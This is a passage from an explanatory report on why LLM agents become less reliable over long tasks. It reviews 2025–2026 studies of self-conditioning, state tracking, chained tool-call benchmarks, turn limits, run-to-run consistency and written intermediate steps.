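Adding steps to a task can also lower a model's accuracy on the steps that come before them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, on chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next calculation. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when 24 more steps followed. In another part of the study, the model always saw all 48 steps, and its accuracy on the first 24 was about 4 percentage points higher when it was asked for only those results than when it was asked for all 48.

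A survival curve is based on the assumption that a long task is a short task with more work added at the end. That assumption failed in this experiment, because lengthening the task also made its opening steps less reliable. Part of the drop in reliability between short and long tasks may therefore come from a higher risk of error starting at the first step.

### What larger models, reasoning and shorter histories change

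Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but size did not reduce self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues extended the rewritten-history test to three models with more than 200 billion parameters: Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. When the history contained no errors, all three had close to perfect accuracy at turn 100, but their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of wrong replies in the history increased.

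Reasoning made a bigger difference. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, may weaken its tendency to continue patterns in the context. The test also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn afresh. Its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers.

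Gemma3 models continued to self-condition when asked to think step by step, although this test is harder to interpret. The researchers had to keep the earlier working in the history, because otherwise the models stopped writing any. The researchers also had to invent flawed working to match the wrong answers. The evidence that reasoning removes self-conditioning comes only from Qwen3.

Some errors in a reasoning model's context can still lower its accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and told them to check these and write a new one. On 132 of the harder questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Qwen3-32B scored 58% with no failed solutions, 34% with one and 23% with two. On most of the study's tests, accuracy still fell when the prompt clearly labelled the solution as wrong.

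Cheng and colleagues' clearest evidence for the cause comes from a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. With a failed solution in their context, the models made new attempts that were closer to it in structure than attempts made without it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were much less affected, losing at most about 6 percentage points, but they were tested only on competition mathematics.

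The two experiments put different kinds of error in the context. In the dictionary task, the earlier answers concern other words, so they contain little that the model could reuse. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the context contains a failed solution to the same problem, and the model can copy its approach. An agent trying to fix a bug for the third time, with two failed patches in its context, is closer to this second case.

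Removing old turns is another remedy. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context, and the model stayed accurate for longer as they made this window smaller. They attribute the gain to having fewer of the model's past errors in the context. But a smaller window also shortens the context, so this test alone can't separate the two effects.

The dictionary task suits this remedy unusually well because the latest total summarises everything before it. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum information that a task requires an agent to keep. They count the possible histories that could require different answers later. If there are N, the agent needs log2(N) bits. An agent that has to report only a sum can forget the numbers that went into it, but one that might later need any of 16 stored values has to keep all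 16.

In one test, agents stored 16 labelled values and then answered 48 questions about them. Accuracy was 99.7% when the harness kept 16 records in the context and 9.2% when it kept only 2. In another test, restoring the missing value corrected every affected answer, while adding irrelevant text of the same length corrected none. Newer models have this problem too, because no model can use a value that isn't in its context and that it can't recover. The study covered four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6.

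The delivery firm's lookup is somewhere in between. After opening order 5520, the agent could forget customer C-114 and still reach the right extension, but it would lose the number it needs to check later records.

Asking the model to check its own work was less successful. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total in every turn and, if necessary, add up all the numbers again. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. The check is another long calculation, so it can go wrong in the same way as the original.

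An outside source of the correct value is more dependable. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a count of the records so far, then either copy a code and add two numbers or, if the code had appeared before, mark it as a duplicate. Over 20 runs, the count was correct in all 8,000 steps. Errors in recognising duplicates became about six times as frequent after step 200, partly because some repeats were then much further back.

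Serval then changed one count in the model's history to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The test program could supply this reminder because it had the correct count. A harness can do the same only if it keeps its own record of the value.

Extra text in the prompt can also cause errors. Irrelevant text before every record led to counting errors in all 20 runs. A list of the codes seen so far, meant to help with duplicates, somewhat reduced duplicate errors but also caused counting errors in every run. Serval's findings concern one small model, and the task is so simple that the model may have just been continuing a number sequence. Still, they suggest testing a reminder on the whole task, since it may help one part and harm another.

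### Later models and other controlled tasks

The dictionary results are for models from 2025. Dai and Fan tested three later models on similar tasks in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, first released in May 2026 and since revised. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each prompt contained a complete task, and the model gave one final answer.

Dai and Fan compared counting a row of identical items with four other tasks. In a single lookup, the model had to find one word's number in a table. For a pointer chain, the prompt listed links between words in shuffled order, and the model had to follow them to the last word and report its number. This is the same as the eight-record lookup, except that all the records are already in the prompt. For a running total, the prompt gave a starting value and a list of amounts to add or subtract. In the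 last task, the model followed a table of rules that moved a simple machine between four states. The table shows the length at which each model no longer gave the exact answer most of the time.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lookup, by table size | No limit up to 1,000 | No limit up to 1,000 | No limit up to 1,000 |
| Pointer chain, by links | 299 | No limit up to 320 | No limit up to 320 |
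| Running total, by changes | No limit up to 320 | No limit up to 320 | 276 |
| Four-state machine, by inputs | No limit up to 320 | No limit up to 320 | No limit up to 320 |
| Counting identical items | 89 | 115 | 352 |

All three models answered correctly every time the task was a single lookup. There were some errors on the longer tasks, even below the limits shown. GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, got 95% of its running totals right, which would be about one uncorrected error per 3,000 steps if its errors were spread evenly over the steps.

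This is a large advance on Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, but the tests differ. In Dai and Fan's running total, the amounts are in the prompt, so the model has nothing to look up. It also sees all of them at once and has no long history of its own replies. This test is closer to Sinha and colleagues' test of adding given numbers to a total than to their full task, and the result doesn't show whether these models self-condition.

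Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra could clearly follow pointer chains for more steps than they could count. The comparison is open for Gemini 3.7 Flash, because the longest chain had 320 links and the model could count to 352. One model could follow 299 links but lost count after 89 identical items. Dai and Fan's explanation is that each word in a chain is a landmark. A model that writes "now at *river*" can find *river* in the prompt and continue from there, but one that writes "50 so far" while counting a row of identical letters has nothing in the row to show which letter was the fiftieth.

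They measured counting in 205 models, and every model with a clear result eventually lost count, typically at about 50 items and at 627 at most. Across 77 models, turning on reasoning did not change the median, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Records with their own identifiers, like those at the delivery firm, should be easier to work through than hundreds of identical entries.

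Models can miscopy a long row of identical entries even when they don't have to count them. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy such a row into a tool call. One copied perfectly up to 420 entries and the other up to 448. On longer rows, they left out or repeated whole blocks, so the tool received the wrong data without any warning.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on arithmetic procedures. The model receives two numbers and a list of instructions such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and has to return the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% for procedures of 5 steps to 20% for 95 steps. The 15 models could write out their working. All were open-weight, and they ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to the 1.1-trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5.

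The average fell much more slowly than a constant error rate would predict. A success rate of 63% on 5 steps implies a step accuracy of about 91%, and at that accuracy only about 1 in 6,500 procedures with 95 steps would succeed. The slower decline is probably because the average mixes very different models and kinds of arithmetic, much as METR's results mix easy and hard tasks. Two of the models, Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B, were close to zero at every length. An average over such a mixture shouldn't be used as an estimate for any one agent.

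Longer procedures also differed from shorter ones in ways other than length. Some consist entirely of multiplications, so the numbers can become enormous, while the dictionary task adds only one- or two-digit numbers at each step. In many failures, the model made no calculation error but stopped early or never gave an answer. Among models that showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%.

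Accuracy also depends on factors that the number of steps doesn't measure, such as how far back a needed value lies. When steps could use results from up to seven steps earlier, average accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower than when they used only the latest result. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) tested models on machines that move between states according to fixed rules. Having many possible actions in each state hurt accuracy more than having many states.

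*LongCoT*, a set of 2,500 problems released in 2026, is closer to open-ended work. The problems come from chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning, over many steps that depend on each other. At release, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%, although leading models could do each step on its own. Both models have since had successors, so these scores are a baseline. Because the model also has to plan its own route through each problem, a low score may come from poor planning as well as from errors in execution. The dictionary task was built to separate the two.

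### What the tasks leave out

Sinha and colleagues regard improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The dictionary task has one correct action at every step, while an agent at work usually has many to choose from, and several plans may succeed in different numbers of steps. Real tools also return errors and unexpected results, and a website may change while the agent is using it. But a real agent can often go back and fix a mistake, which strict task accuracy doesn't credit. It can also avoid some of these steps by using a short program to add up the numbers.

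To see whether self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs that other researchers had labelled by cause. The runs came from three agent tests: GAIA, which asks questions that require research; ALFWorld, which sets household tasks in a text-based world; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Sinha's team estimated that agents repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed in about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop.

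Those percentages are rough. They depend on judgements about labels such as "inefficient plan", and an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try. In the dictionary task, Sinha and colleagues could correct the history and see whether the later errors went away. Nobody did this for the failed agent runs, so it is unclear how many would have succeeded with a clean history.

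## Chains of tool calls and long realistic tasks

Researchers have also tested agents on more realistic tasks involving web services, documents and websites. They lengthened these tasks in different ways and got very different results. In one test, the success rate on chains of 20 subtasks was nearly twice what you would expect from multiplying the success rates of the individual subtasks. In another, agents that almost always completed the shortest tasks failed most tasks at the next level.

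### How APIFlow-Bench builds and grades a chain

Wan and colleagues designed APIFlow-Bench so that the same subtasks appear both alone and in chains. The agent works with simulated web services, and each subtask starts with something already broken, as in a request to a help desk. In one, a nightly download has failed because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and return it with its reference number. The error message shows where to renew the token. An outdated version of the service is also available, but it returns different numbers.

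A language model wrote the subtasks one after another within a "world", a set of simulated services with a continuing storyline. Each subtask starts from the state left by a successful run of the previous one. Some depend on earlier results, such as an identifier that a service created several subtasks before. Wan's team kept a subtask only if a second model solved it in at least three of ten attempts.

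The finished test has 241 single subtasks and 226 chains. They come from 13 worlds, 11 of which have the full 20 subtasks. An agent attempting a chain starts from the world's original state and receives only one short goal, centred on the last subtask. It has to redo whatever earlier work that goal depends on.

A run must pass two checks. The state check traces the required value in the agent's workspace back to its source. The answer check compares the agent's final answer with the correct one, field by field. It ignores differences in formatting, but fails an answer that omits the reference number or puts the value inside a paragraph of text. In a chain of subtasks, the grader applies both checks to the last subtask. It checks the state after an earlier subtask only if later work depends on that state.

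### Success on 20 subtasks

Wan and colleagues tested 19 models five times on every task. Average success was 93% on single subtasks and 61% on the 20-subtask chains of all eleven full-length worlds. In two of those worlds, no model completed the 20-subtask chain in any attempt. Average success on the 20-subtask chains of the other nine was 74%.

Which figure is fairer depends on why every model failed in those worlds. The grader there checks intermediate steps that the short goal doesn't mention. A reference solution passes, so the chains are solvable. Wan and colleagues don't establish whether the models failed because the chains are too hard for them or because the goal omits something an agent needs to know.

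To test the multiplication rule, they multiplied the success rates of the single subtasks in each chain, separately for each model and world so that mixing strong and weak models could not create a gap. For GPT-5.5, they also made a simpler estimate by raising its average success rate on single subtasks, 94.9%, to the twentieth power.

| Chain | Predicted by multiplication | Observed |
|---|---|---|
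| 2 subtasks, 19 models, nine worlds | 84% | 84% |
| 20 subtasks, 19 models, nine worlds | 41% | 74% |
| 20 subtasks, GPT-5.5, eleven worlds | 35% | 73% |

GPT-5.5's 73% success rate includes the two worlds that no model passed. On the other nine its rate was 89%, which makes the gap even larger. The close match at two subtasks is partly luck, because large differences in individual worlds cancelled out.

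All these averages are imprecise. Five attempts in the same world are weak evidence of how an agent would do in a new one, so the effective sample is eleven worlds rather than 1,045 runs. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 is 45.5% to 90.9%. The intervals of all 19 models overlap, so the test can't rank them on long chains.

### Why multiplication predicts too many failures

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the prediction counts a failure on any of the 20 subtasks, while the grader doesn't count failures on earlier subtasks that the final goal doesn't need. Second, an agent that can handle a world's early subtasks can usually handle its later ones too, so failures cluster in some worlds and models instead of occurring independently on each subtask.

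The study doesn't measure how much each explanation contributes, but selective grading probably matters a great deal. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls, too few to cover all 20 subtasks, since the token request alone needs at least two calls. Many runs must therefore have skipped some subtasks, and an agent can't fail a subtask it never has to do. To that extent, p^n gives the wrong answer because fewer than 20 steps were required.

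The failed runs also don't look like a gradual accumulation of errors. In 169 of the 219 failed runs in the nine worlds (77%), the agent had brought the services to the correct state and passed every state check, but failed the answer check. Its final answer contained a wrong value, lacked a field or was not in the required form.

But 167 of those 169 failures came from only two worlds, where the success rates were 4% and 18%. Without these two worlds, there are about 50 failures in 665 runs, a success rate of about 92%, which is almost the same as on single subtasks. Nearly all of the fall from 93% to 74% therefore comes from two final answers that most models got wrong. Models may have real difficulty reporting results after a long job, or those two requests may be unusual. Wan and colleagues conclude that a longer chain exposes the agent to more situations, one of which may be a kind it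 can't handle, rather than lowering the success rate by a fixed amount for each subtask.

### Tests in which success falls faster

Other tests of tool use show a much steeper decline. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had an agent pursue realistic goals on 121 real servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They recorded its successful runs and extracted from each a list of required effects, such as a call to a suitable tool or a certain value appearing in a result. They then tested whether 24 other agents could produce the same effects.

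A task counted as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. On average across the models, agents solved 39% of tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools, 23% of those that needed three or four, and 13% of those that needed five or more.

The grading explains part of the difference from APIFlow-Bench. Kamiński and colleagues require every listed effect, so each effect added to the list is another way to fail. To give every model the same conditions, their harness also replays recorded server responses and returns an error for any call without a close match in the recording. An agent that finds a different valid solution therefore fails, and a longer task gives it more opportunities to leave the recorded path. Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 74% of one model's results but on about 95% of the passes, so most of the disputed results were ones the grader had marked as failures.

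The longer tasks were also harder in other ways. Models solved about 40% of tasks whose main difficulty was a single tool that resembled another, but about 14% of tasks that involved choosing between servers and combining several steps. The drop from 39% to 13% therefore reflects both greater length and harder choices.

Agents show a similar decline over even fewer steps when they answer questions about documents. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote a collection of financial and insurance documents and 41 questions about them. Each question is labelled with the number of linked look-ups it should need. One asks whether a fund may add to an investment. To answer it, the agent has to find the version of the fund's rules in force on the date of a meeting, the relevant clause in that version, and the fund's current value in a monthly report. None of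 these documents mentions the others.

Sánchez tested six leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, three times on each question. The agent had only the documents that contained the answer in one condition and the whole collection in the other. The table averages the results of the six models.

| Labelled look-ups | Questions | Accuracy with only the needed documents | Accuracy with the whole collection |
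|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 97% |
| 3 | 9 | 93% | 80% |
| 4 | 17 | 84% | 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 66% | 57% |

In Dai and Fan's pointer chains, current models followed about 300 links between words in a prompt. Here they often failed after five. Each of the delivery firm's records names the next one to open, as the words in a pointer chain do. In Sánchez's collection, the agent has to work out which document comes next and whether it has the right version. Giving the agent the whole collection makes this harder, and it increased the number of tool calls by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2, depending on the model, even though the task required no more look-ups.

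The exact rates are uncertain. Only seven questions are labeled "5", and Sánchez did not verify that any question needs its stated number of look-ups. The grader also rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Sánchez later found that two questions were faulty.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest drop in success, on a set of tests called HORIZON. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms, and the agents used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both models from 2025. In all four areas, success fell abruptly once tasks passed a certain length, which was very short for websites and longer for operating systems and databases.

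For the robot arms, Claude's success rate fell from 96% at the shortest level to 26%, 11% and 4% at the next three. GPT-5-mini's fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%. A constant failure rate can't plausibly explain these drops. To explain Claude's first drop, the tasks at the second level would have to be about 36 times as long as those at the first, but the robot only had to move three coloured cubes.

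The agent's lack of feedback is a more likely cause. It had to write the whole sequence of robot movements before the simulator ran it. If a cube slipped or blocked the next movement, the agent could not see this and change its plan. For the website and operating-system tests, the choice of starting tasks also exaggerates the first drop. Wang and colleagues began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in an initial run, so some of them were bound to go less well on another attempt, even at the same length.

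### Required length and permitted length

A long task can also fail because the harness stops the agent before it has finished. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) show in *Odysseys* how much this can affect a result. They collected 200 long web tasks, most of them derived from people's browsing histories, and ran agents on live websites. In one task, the agent must make a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons in New York and leave each surgeon's profile page open in its own tab. Tasks have about six requirements on average, which another model checks against screenshots of the run. The agent succeeds only if it meets all of a task's requirements.

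The harness limited every run to 100 turns, which Jang and colleagues call steps. Under this limit, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 98% of easy tasks, 72% of medium ones and 11% of hard ones, or 44.5% overall. From these figures alone, the agent seems to break down on long tasks, much as in HORIZON.

Jang and colleagues then doubled the limit.

| Turns allowed | Tasks that Opus 4.6 completed |
|---|---|
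| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

Raising the turn limit to 200 increased success on 76 hard tasks from about 10% to 65%. The lower limit caused most of the apparent breakdown. The agent was still making useful progress when the harness stopped it, and it met requirements at about the same rate per turn under both limits. Even with 200 turns, 14.5% of runs reached the limit.

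More turns help only if the agent can use them to make progress. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, completed only one of the same 76 tasks within 100 turns, and still only one within 200. Only about a tenth of its runs reached the limit. It often switched back and forth between tabs without getting closer to the goal. Extra turns also didn't fix some of Opus 4.6's failures. It sometimes kept collecting information and never wrote the document the user had asked for. On some tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed and correct plan, then ended the run after a few turns without carrying it out.

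A task that requires more steps gives an agent more chances to fail, but a higher limit on turns gives it more chances to finish or repair a mistake. A comparison of long and short runs that ignores this difference can overstate or understate the effect of length on reliability. Long runs may look unreliable because agents use more turns when they are stuck, or because the harness cuts off the hardest tasks.

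Odysseys also helps test the two explanations for the APIFlow-Bench result. With the 100-turn limit, Opus 4.6 met 69% of all requirements. If it met each one independently, it would complete a task with six requirements only about 10% of the time, but it completed 44.5% of tasks. Selective grading can't explain the gap, because every requirement counts, so successes must cluster in certain tasks. Differences in task difficulty explain part of this clustering, but it also appears among the hard tasks. There the agent met 53% of requirements and completed 11% of tasks, compared with the roughly 2% expected if it met requirements independently. The turn limit adds to the clustering, since stopping a run can leave several requirements unmet at once.

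### Length in human time

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured a task's length by their estimate of how long a person would need. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. The table gives the results for a basic agent loop. The last three columns show partial credit, the average share of a task's subtasks that the agents completed, weighted by importance.

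| Estimated human time | Full success | Coding, partial credit | Web research, partial credit | Documents, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Performance on coding tasks fell by half, but on document tasks it hardly changed. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a coding task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25. People read slowly, but a model can take in a whole file with one call. An agent's record on hour-long document tasks is therefore a poor guide to its performance on hour-long coding tasks.

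The models included in the average also differed widely. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 80% on the longest, and Mistral Nemo fell from 54% to 8%.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if success rates multiplied. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as the shortest ones, so the predicted success rate is 0.76 to the fourth power, or 33%. The actual rate was 22%.

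This conclusion depends heavily on the factor of four. In human time, the two groups are much further apart than that. With a factor of ten, the prediction would be 6%, and the same result would show a slower decline than multiplication predicts. Even with a factor of four, the claim doesn't hold for all the models. DeepSeek V3 achieved 85%, compared with a predicted 74%. Across the ten models, the predictions average 46%, somewhat below the observed 50.5%. The harness also stopped runs that used too many steps or more than 120,000 input tokens, so some of the failures on long tasks may be due to these limits, as in Odysseys.

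### Many tasks in one session

A session can also become long without any single task getting longer. A coding assistant may fix one bug after another while its conversation, notes and files accumulate. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 ordinary tasks in a row and compared each result with the same agent's result on the same task in a fresh session. Some tasks were errands on a simulated smartphone, and others were problems to fix in real software projects.

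The accumulated history had little effect on the two strongest models. On average, the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 1.7 and 0.3 percentage points, respectively, of their results in fresh sessions. DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by 5.9 points, even though it had done about as well as the others on the software tasks in fresh sessions.

The effect is small partly because these tasks don't form a chain. An agent that fails to fix the tenth bug can still fix the eleventh, because the harness supplies the correct starting code each time. The smartphone tasks are less protected from earlier mistakes, which remain in the apps. Self-conditioning could still lower success in both settings, but the history also contains useful knowledge. A difference close to zero may therefore mean that both effects are small or that they cancel out.

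Froger and colleagues found signs of both. All three models wrote 20% to 60% less text per task than in fresh sessions, and on the software tasks they inspected fewer files before making a change. They reused what they had learned about a project, as well as small programs they had written for earlier tasks. This saved effort but carried hidden assumptions forward. In one smartphone session, the agent wrote a program for fetching contacts that stopped at 130 records, and reused it in later tasks. Runs that used programs with a fixed limit succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 87% for runs whose programs checked that they had every record. The agents chose which kind of program to write, so other differences between the runs may explain part of that gap.

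The result also depends on how much history is in the model's context. In the main tests, the context window was 200,000 tokens, and the harness summarised older material as the window filled up. On the software tasks, Froger and colleagues also tried a window of a million tokens, which kept far more of the original history. All three models then did worse than in fresh sessions, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. The small drop in the main tests therefore may not generalise beyond these models and this harness, and the drop may be larger for an agent that keeps its full history.

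### Failing sometimes and failing always

In the earlier example, agent A could fail on any lookup, while agent B always failed on the same one. Running a real agent several times on the same tasks shows which of the two it resembles. In APIFlow-Bench, every model solved between 85% and 92% of the 467 tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share solved in all five ranged from 42% to 86%. The models therefore differed much more in consistency than in how many tasks they could solve at least once.

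GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest consistency. It succeeded in 68.5% of single attempts but solved only 42% of tasks in all five attempts. Many of its failures were on tasks it could do. If a program can check the result and a failed attempt does no damage, retrying would help this agent a lot.

The leading models, by contrast, had a pass^5 only about two to four points below their average success rate. If an agent had an 88% chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, its pass^5 would be 53%. The leading models must therefore succeed nearly every time on most tasks and fail nearly every time on the rest, so repeating a failed task would seldom help. Some of the tasks they always fail may also be flawed, like the chains with unstated requirements.

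The strongest agents in DynamicMCPBench show the same pattern at a lower level of success. They solved about half of the tasks in all three attempts, and their success rate on single attempts was only seven or eight percentage points higher. If attempts were independent, the same average success rate would give a pass^3 of about 20%. For 31% of the tasks, no model succeeded in all three attempts. Neither study breaks these figures down by chain length, so they don't show whether longer chains make agents less consistent.

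*No Reset* shows that agents become less consistent as history accumulates. The share of tasks a model solved at least once barely changed, but the share it solved every time (pass^3) fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. For GPT-5.4 on the software tasks, average success fell by 0.2 points and pass^3 by 7.6. The agent failed about as often as before, but its failures were spread over more tasks. A company that tracked only average success would miss this change, even though its users could no longer rely on the agent for some tasks it had always solved.

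## Writing down intermediate results

To open the second record in the delivery firm's lookup, the agent has to write "order 5520" in its tool call. The call stays in the context, so the agent has recorded an intermediate result even if nobody asked for one. But an agent that fetches 20 invoices to find their total can make all 20 calls without writing a subtotal, and then has to add up 20 numbers. Its success may depend on whether it writes subtotals along the way.

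### Why written steps help

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. If it has to answer immediately, it must fit the whole calculation into one pass, but if it writes a subtotal first, it can use that subtotal as input to the next pass. For example, to add the values 88, −31 and −64 from the dictionary task, a model can write "88, 57, −7" and do only one addition at a time.

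*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* traces this idea to *Show Your Work* by Nye and colleagues (2021), which called the written intermediate steps a scratchpad. Chain-of-thought prompting applies the same idea by having the user ask the model to reason step by step before answering.

Sinha and colleagues measured the difference with a second version of the dictionary task. The model received many words in a single turn and had to return the sum of their numbers. The researchers searched for the largest number of words each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy.

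| Model | Written reasoning | Words summed at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 | No | 6 at most |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, but DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. If errors are spread evenly over the steps, GPT-5's score corresponds to about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. These results are from September 2025. Dai and Fan's running totals from 2026 stop at 320 changes, so they can't show whether newer models exceed GPT-5's 2,176.

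The majority votes described earlier helped only slightly, even though the replies together used about as many tokens as written reasoning would have. Each reply started from scratch, so none could build on another's subtotal.

The limit of six words applies to these models and may not be permanent. In theory, a model could learn to add a long list in one pass, because the additions don't have to happen in order. Multiplying a chain of matrices in one pass is probably harder, so the researchers tested that too. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two 2 × 2 matrices.

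### The same questions with and without steps

In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied what 18 models wrote while keeping the questions the same. In one question, Leo has 15 points, Carol gives Leo 2, and Leo loses 2 and then 3. The model has to say how many points Leo has at the end (12). Each of the 60 questions had three, five or seven such updates, all visible in the prompt. In the table, the last number in each reply counts as the answer.

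| Instruction | Token limit | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the final number | 16 | 33% |
| Give only the final number | 512 | 51% |
| Write steps, then the answer on the last line | 512 | 88% |

Accuracy rose in the second row because some models wrote out steps despite the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero under the 16-token limit because it ran out of tokens on all 60 questions, but it got all 60 right with 512 tokens. Its zero therefore doesn't measure its ability to calculate without writing. GPT-4.1-mini's results are easier to interpret because it never reached the limit. It answered 36 questions correctly under the 16-token limit, 35 under the 512-token limit and all 60 when told to write steps.

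With written steps, 12 of the 18 models made no errors, and the three smallest made 120 of the 130 errors. GPT-5.2 got 56 questions right under the 16-token limit, so a strong model can work through a short chain without writing down the steps. Under the same limit, no model answered more than 2 of 20 questions correctly when the chain had 50 or more updates. Hou and colleagues did not repeat these longer questions with written steps, so their results don't show how the benefit of writing changes with chain length.

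### New reasoning and old notes

Writing lets a model calculate more before its next action and leaves notes for later. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated these effects in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. It was occasionally told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could work this out from the history, which stayed in the prompt. They varied whether the model reasoned before each command and whether its earlier reasoning also stayed in the prompt.

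The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one.

| Reasoning | Up to 8 turns | 16 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Before each command, then removed | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Before each command, then kept | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Most of the gain came from reasoning at the time of the action. Keeping the old reasoning made no clear difference in the short runs but helped in the longer ones.

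Old notes can also mislead an agent. In another test, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a new message then announced that its lock had changed. When Qwen3-8B gave its next command without reasoning first, it still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the prompt, compared with 10 of 75 without them. Reasoning before the command reduced the 31 errors to 21. In all 21 cases, the same file's lock had also changed earlier in the run, and the model may have confused the two changes. Numbering the announcements reduced errors from 26 to 13 in a new comparison.

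The benefit depended on the content of the reasoning. Neither an equally long row of dots nor an accurate table of the files' current states worked in its place. A mistaken note can also override correct evidence elsewhere in the prompt. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history with one different lock, the agent acted on it even though its own history contradicted it.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) replayed moments when a new work order asked for a step the agent had already finished, and varied the agent's input. Giving Qwen3-235B an accurate checklist of completed steps made it repeat them less often, but did not stop it completely. The model relied more on the structured record of its own actions, and an instruction naming the step helped most.

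An agent that keeps its notes in an external memory may still retrieve the wrong one. Mehrotra and colleagues tested four memory systems. Agents using one of them, Mem0, recalled stored values correctly 99.6% of the time but got only 37% of steps right when keeping a running sum. Graphiti, the best of the four on the sum, reached 77%. Agents using Mem0 were right 86% of the time when tracking a maximum. The sum may have been harder because it usually changes at every step, so more old versions accumulate than for a maximum.

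### The MD5 experiment

The MD5 checksum in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* requires a much longer chain. The model carries four numbers, a, b, c and d, each up to ten digits long, through 64 rounds of tool calls. Each round works as follows:

1. The model requests the constants for the round.
2. It sends b, c and d to a tool, which returns a mixed value and says which part of the message to use next.
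3. It sends these results to another tool, along with a and b, and receives a new number.
4. It rearranges the four numbers without a tool. The old d becomes a, the old c becomes d, the old b becomes c, and the new number becomes b.

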